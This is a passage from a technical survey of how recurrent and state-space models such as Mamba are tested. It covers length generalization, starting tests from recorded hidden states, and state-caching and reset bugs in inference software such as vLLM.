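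The clusters can also help testers choose which inputs to check first. Altering an image usually leaves its correct label unchanged, but for new recordings or texts, a person often has to check each answer by hand, so it saves work to start with the inputs that are most likely to fail. Golshanrad and Faghih train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no rules, to predict these failures from the path that an input takes through the clusters. Its AUC was between 0.87 and 0.93, compared with 0.79 to 0.87 when they used DeepStellar's grid. To train the tree, they needed a set of inputs with known errors.

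The most useful information for the tree was where the run ended. Among training inputs that finished in the same cluster, the tree uses the share that received the same answer as the new input. This share accounted for 78% of the tree's predictive information, while moves that never occurred in training accounted for 5% and new states for 1%. A search guided by coverage looks for unfamiliar states and moves, but in this experiment they were of little use in predicting whether the network would be wrong.

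The network also uses the final state to choose its answer. If that state falls among the final states of training inputs with other answers, the decision is probably close, and the network's confidence score might reveal this without any clusters. Golshanrad and Faghih do not compare their predictor with that score, so it is uncertain how much the rest of the trace adds. Their inputs also have fixed lengths, with 28 steps for each digit and 124 for each voice command.

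## Do tests on short sequences predict behaviour on long ones?

Most experiments on hidden-state coverage used inputs of one fixed length, so they do not show whether a network that passes its tests will handle longer inputs. The best evidence comes from Mamba and similar language models, because developers train them on texts of limited length and often use them on longer ones. These models can run for any number of steps, but their predictions may become much worse once the text exceeds the training length.

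### Measuring performance at each position

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, measure how well a model predicts each token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model gives the true token at position t the probability q,

position-wise perplexity at t = exp(average of −log q over many texts)

Suppose that at position 100 a model gives the true token a probability of 1/4 in half of the texts and 1/16 in the other half. Its perplexity there is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. A model generalizes to longer sequences, in their definition, if its perplexity never again rises above the lowest value it reached within the training length. (Taken literally, this also requires perplexity to stay exactly at that minimum for the rest of the training length, which real measurements will rarely do.)

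*Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) points out a weakness in this measure. Tokens late in a document may be easier to predict even for a model that sees no more context, so a flat curve can hide some decline in performance. One remedy is to score the same tokens repeatedly, with more text before them each time.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained Mamba-2 models and gated linear attention models, a related design, on sequences of various lengths. When the training sequences were too short, perplexity rose steeply on longer ones, and larger models needed longer training sequences to avoid this. More training could also cause the failure. A Mamba-2 model with 85 million parameters, trained on 1,024-token sequences, failed on longer ones only after more than about 13 billion tokens of training, 7.5 times the amount that the Chinchilla rule, a common guideline, recommends for its size.

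In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported a similar effect in a larger model that they trained on 512-token sequences. As training went on, the model became better at retrieving a number from texts within the training length and worse at retrieving it from longer ones. A developer who tested only short texts would therefore miss the decline.

### Too much influence from the distant past

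A recurrent model could avoid the problem by ignoring everything except the most recent stretch of text, since it would then never face more context than in training. To find out how much the older text matters, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compare two predictions for the token after position T. For one, the model reads the whole text, and for the other, it starts from a zero state at position t:

effective remembrance at t = distance between the two predictions

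The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 1. If the model assigns two possible tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 given the full text, and 0.5 and 0.5 given the shortened text, the effective remembrance is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. In ordinary text, removing a few tokens from thousands of positions back should barely change the prediction. But removing the first tokens substantially changed the prediction at position 8,192 for a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens.

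In the public Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, the standard deviation of the state's entries almost doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192. Some parts of the state caused this increase, while most stayed stable.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu base their unexplored states hypothesis on these results. A model's states late in a text may differ from its early ones, even though the inputs are similar. Under the hypothesis, a model trained for a long time on short sequences adapts closely to the early states and performs poorly when a long sequence produces different ones.

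### Four ways to start a training sequence

If this is correct, showing the model realistic late states should fix the problem even if every training sequence stays short. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested this by training public Mamba-2 models for another 100 steps, about 0.02% of the original training, with four kinds of starting state:

| Method | Starting state | Result on longer texts |
|---|---|---|
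| Random noise | Independent random numbers with one fixed variance | Slight gain for the 370-million-parameter model, none for the two larger ones |
| Fitted noise | Random numbers with the mean and variance of real final states | Large gain for 370 and 780 million, failure for 1.3 billion |
| State passing | Final state of a different sequence | Success up to 32,000 tokens for all three |
| Truncated backpropagation through time | Final state of the previous part of the same text | Success up to 32,000 tokens for all three |

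The method worked better when the starting states more closely resembled real ones. With 500 steps, models trained on 2,048-token sequences kept their perplexity low up to 128,000 tokens. State passing also worked for Mamba-1, which needed 1,000 steps, and for gated linear attention.

Low perplexity does not prove that a model uses distant information, so the study also included tasks that require it. On BABILong, a set of questions about facts scattered through long texts, state passing improved a 780-million-parameter model and gave reasonable results up to 256,000 tokens. After training with fitted noise on a retrieval task, the same model found a five-digit number in texts of that length every time. The gain on copying was smaller. Models that had learned to copy sequences of 50 to 100 tokens got 27% of the characters right at length 300, and state passing raised this to 47%.

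It would have counted against the hypothesis if a model trained on realistic late states had still failed, if unrealistic noise had worked just as well, or if perplexity had risen in a model whose states had stopped changing. None of this happened in the experiments on text. State passing may, however, teach the model to ignore old content, because the starting state comes from an unrelated text. Truncated backpropagation takes its starting state from the same text and worked about equally well, so learning to ignore the past probably does not fully explain why state passing works.

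### Forgetting, capacity and late signals

Chen and colleagues argue instead that Mamba-2 fails because its state is so large that, on short training sequences, the model can keep nearly everything and never learns to forget. On longer texts, old and new information then interfere with each other. In one layer of a 370-million-parameter model, three of the eight parts they plotted still kept more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens. Beyond 16,000 tokens, the models often could not retrieve even a number that had appeared very recently.

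Forcing the model to forget helped without further training. One method multiplies the fraction of the old state kept at each step by 0.9999. Even if the model would otherwise forget nothing, this leaves 45% of an old contribution after 8,000 steps and 4% after 32,000. The method also weakens new inputs, which made predictions on short texts worse.

Chen and colleagues then trained models of different sizes on sequences of different lengths. The shortest training length at which a model learned to forget reliably grew in proportion to the size of its state:

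threshold = 5.172 · state size − 4.469

If the formula counts tokens in thousands and state entries in millions, the threshold for the 370-million-parameter model is about 60,000 tokens. Yet Buitrago Ruiz and Gu made a public model of that size work on 32,000-token texts with training sequences of only 2,048 tokens. State passing reduces the apparent conflict, because it carries states over from batch to batch and resets each one with a probability of only 10%. The average starting state therefore reflects about nine earlier sequences, or 18,000 tokens, and about 4% of starting states reflect more than 60,000.

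An overfull state is also an unfamiliar one, so both explanations predict that forced forgetting will help. Other results point in different directions. State passing made the states larger at almost every position and the model still worked, which suggests that large states are not harmful in themselves. But it also reduced the influence of distant tokens, as the forgetting explanation would predict. (The papers even disagree about the training length of the public Mamba-2 models, which is 2,048 tokens according to one and 8,000 according to the other, so it is uncertain how far beyond their training some of the failures began.)

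*Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (2026) reports that Mamba trades performance at some lengths for performance at others. Training on longer sequences made it significantly worse on short ones. Training on a narrower range of lengths improved results within that range but made them decline faster outside it. A model that passes tests on long inputs may therefore still do poorly on short ones.

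Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) show in *Beyond State Capacity* that Mamba's weakness at looking things up in long texts is not due only to limited state capacity, the usual explanation. They told the models which name to look for before showing them a phonebook, so the models needed to remember only one number. Accuracy still fell gradually as the phonebook grew. Marking the right entry with the word "target" more than doubled an eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phonebooks.

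The reason lies in the gates, which control how strongly each token enters the state. They can use only the information about the token available at the current layer. Without the mark, a token's representation took nearly ten layers to show clearly that it belonged to the right entry, and the gates responded several layers after that. By then, earlier layers had updated their states without giving the number enough weight. Copying the gate values for just ten tokens from the marked run into the unmarked one raised accuracy almost to the marked level. Experience with late states might not fix this kind of failure, because the problem lies in selecting what to store.

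### What short tests leave out

Scores on short inputs may not show which of two models will do better on long ones. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, trained models to track five coloured balls through 2 to 10 swaps. The models are transformers that apply the same block repeatedly to the whole input, rather than reading one element at a time as a recurrent network does, but they also reuse one update over a growing number of steps. Three versions, which differed only in how they represented swaps and positions, all scored 100% at the trained lengths. With 11 to 19 swaps, they scored 90.6%, 18.0% and 0.3%. The best version fell to 4.6% with 20 to 40 swaps and to almost zero beyond that.

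A short test of a recurrent network reaches only states that can occur in the first few steps. The toy network with inputs between −3 and 3 starts its fifth step from a state of at most 12, so no number of tests of up to five steps will show what it does from 13 or 15. Measuring coverage of the hidden state doesn't reveal this gap if the measure counts only states that occur in the training data, as DeepStellar's does. A test suite can reach all of those states without reaching any that occur only in longer runs.

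### Starting a test from a chosen state

A tester can reach late states by setting the network's state and then feeding it a few inputs. If the toy network starts at 15, a single input of 3 gives 18, which exceeds the limit of 16. From zero, the same fault takes six steps to appear.

The chosen state may never occur. The leaky network, which halves its old state before adding the input, also gives 18 if it starts at 30 and receives a 3. But its invariant is that the state never exceeds 6, so the 18 is a false alarm. Testers usually have no such invariant for a large network. Random starting states are especially unreliable. Even after training with noise, the models of Buitrago Ruiz and Gu predicted the first tokens significantly worse when they started from noise instead of zero.

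A safer method is to record states during real long runs and start the tests from those. Each recorded state comes with the inputs that produced it, so the tester can confirm a failure by running the whole sequence from the beginning. If the toy network reached 15 after five inputs of 3 and failed on the next 3, the complete failing test is six 3s. This method works only if the new inputs could follow the old ones. For example, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu avoided state passing for the retrieval task because a state recorded just after the model has output the number might not be a suitable starting point.

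Recording states also saves time. Suppose a tester wants to try 1,000 different ten-step continuations of a 10,000-step input. Running each one from the beginning takes about 10 million steps. Running the long input once and starting each continuation from the recorded state takes 20,000.

The tester has to save everything that passes from one step to the next, including an LSTM's cell vector. Mamba-2 also keeps the last few inputs for a small convolution in each layer, and models that mix recurrent and attention layers keep a cache of earlier tokens. If any part is missing, the test starts from a state that may never occur in use.

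Recorded states cover only the lengths and inputs of the runs they came from. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba-2 model, states at position 2,048 have only about half the spread of those at 8,192, so they would be a poor substitute. If the spread no longer changes with position, as after state passing, earlier samples are more likely to represent later states, though they can still miss rare ones.

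Swapping states can also help find the cause of a known failure. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which studies transformers with repeated blocks, replaced part of the internal state during a long prompt with the corresponding part from a shorter prompt. The model then performed the next steps correctly again, which suggests that the state, rather than the rest of the prompt, caused the failure.

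### Splitting a sequence in two

We can test a recurrent network without knowing the correct answer. If the network processes part of a sequence, saves its state and later continues from it, the outputs should be the same as in one uninterrupted run. With the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3, the toy network's outputs are 0.5, 2, 1 and 0. If we stop after two inputs and carry over the state 2, the last two outputs are still 1 and 0. If the program loses the state and restarts at 0, both are 0. The final output is the same either way, so the test has to compare every output after the split.

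Programs that run language models routinely split sequences. When several requests begin with the same text, the program can save work by processing it once. An attention layer stores a separate entry for each token, so the program can reuse the entries up to any point. A recurrent layer overwrites its state. According to PyTorch, the program cannot roll that state back to an earlier position, so it can only continue from a saved copy. *FrontierReplay* (2026) reports that the widely used program vLLM saves these copies every 528 tokens for one model and every 1,568 for another.

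Errors can occur when a saved state doesn't match the position where processing continues. In *Validating Hybrid-State Cache Recovery for GLM-5.3-Flash with vLLM and LMCache* (Li, 2026), the program restored a state that covered all 3,584 tokens of a prompt but recorded only 3,583 as processed, so it fed the last token to the model again. In the toy network, repeating the second input would give 3.5 instead of 2. The model's text differed from that of an uninterrupted run from the twelfth generated token on, so a comparison of the first ten tokens would have missed the fault.

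Li tested nine prompt lengths, with four generated texts for each. Only two of the 36 texts were wrong, at lengths 3,584 and 5,376. Both lengths are multiples of 1,792, the interval between saved states, and prompts one token shorter or longer caused no error. After a repair, all 36 texts were correct. Tests of this kind should therefore include lengths at the save points and just on either side of them. The result comes from one author and one configuration, so it does not show how common such faults are.

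Rounding makes the comparison harder. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 3 to 2²⁶ twice leaves it unchanged, while adding 6 once gives 2²⁶ + 8. Splitting a prompt can similarly change the order and grouping of additions, and a tiny difference may change a word in the output. Li found that always choosing the most probable token and fixing the random seed were not enough to make the comparison reliable. Both runs also had to divide the prompt at the same points and use the same computing routines.

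*Fix Mamba prefix caching corruption with chunked prefill* (Josephasafg, 2026), a proposed correction to vLLM, describes another cause, in which the program could save a state too early. For example, if vLLM saves in blocks of 2,048 tokens but processes a prompt in parts of 1,800 and 1,100, it may store the first block before its state is complete. Later requests that reuse the block then produce wrong output.

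Moving a state between machines or processors can also corrupt it. In *Shared KV Caching for Replicated 27B Inference* (Li, 2026), a model returned 938639 when it processed a long prompt from scratch or reused its own saved data. A second copy of the model, on another processor, received the data and returned 938624. The transfer did not always wait for earlier operations on the data to finish. With an artificial delay, all 120 test transfers failed, but all 720 succeeded once the program made them wait. The model combines recurrent and attention layers, and the experiments do not show which layers' data caused the wrong answer.

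### Checking that a reset works

The program should reset the state before each new, unrelated sequence so that nothing from the previous one remains. To check this, a tester runs sequence A, resets the network, runs sequence B, and compares B's outputs with those from running B alone. Effective remembrance at the reset must be exactly 0.

To reveal a missing reset, the first sequence, A, has to leave a state that would affect the second. If A is 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3, the toy network ends at 0, so a missing reset would go unnoticed. If A is five 3s and the next input is 3, the network gives 18 without a reset and 3 with one.

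Resets have failed in real systems too. Yu (2026) reports that requests in vLLM could read and write recurrent state in one shared block of memory, so one request could corrupt another. Yu told a reviewer that this had happened with a model called LFM2. In another report, vadiklyutiy (2026) describes how vLLM passed memory from a recurrent layer to an attention layer without clearing it. The attention layer could read the leftover bits as "not a number", a value that remains even after multiplication by zero. The error then spread to other requests and gradually reduced accuracy. A test with only two sequences might miss this fault, because it appears only when the program reuses the affected memory. Neither report gives a failure rate for normal use.

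Further input can leave earlier information in the recurrent state, so it does not replace a reset. Fu, Liu and colleagues (*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, 2026) gave models private facts and then continued with a public conversation. A classifier could still infer the facts from a small, noisy part of the recurrent state, even after later input had updated it many times. The program had kept the state on purpose, but the same information could pass to the next user if a program failed to clear it.
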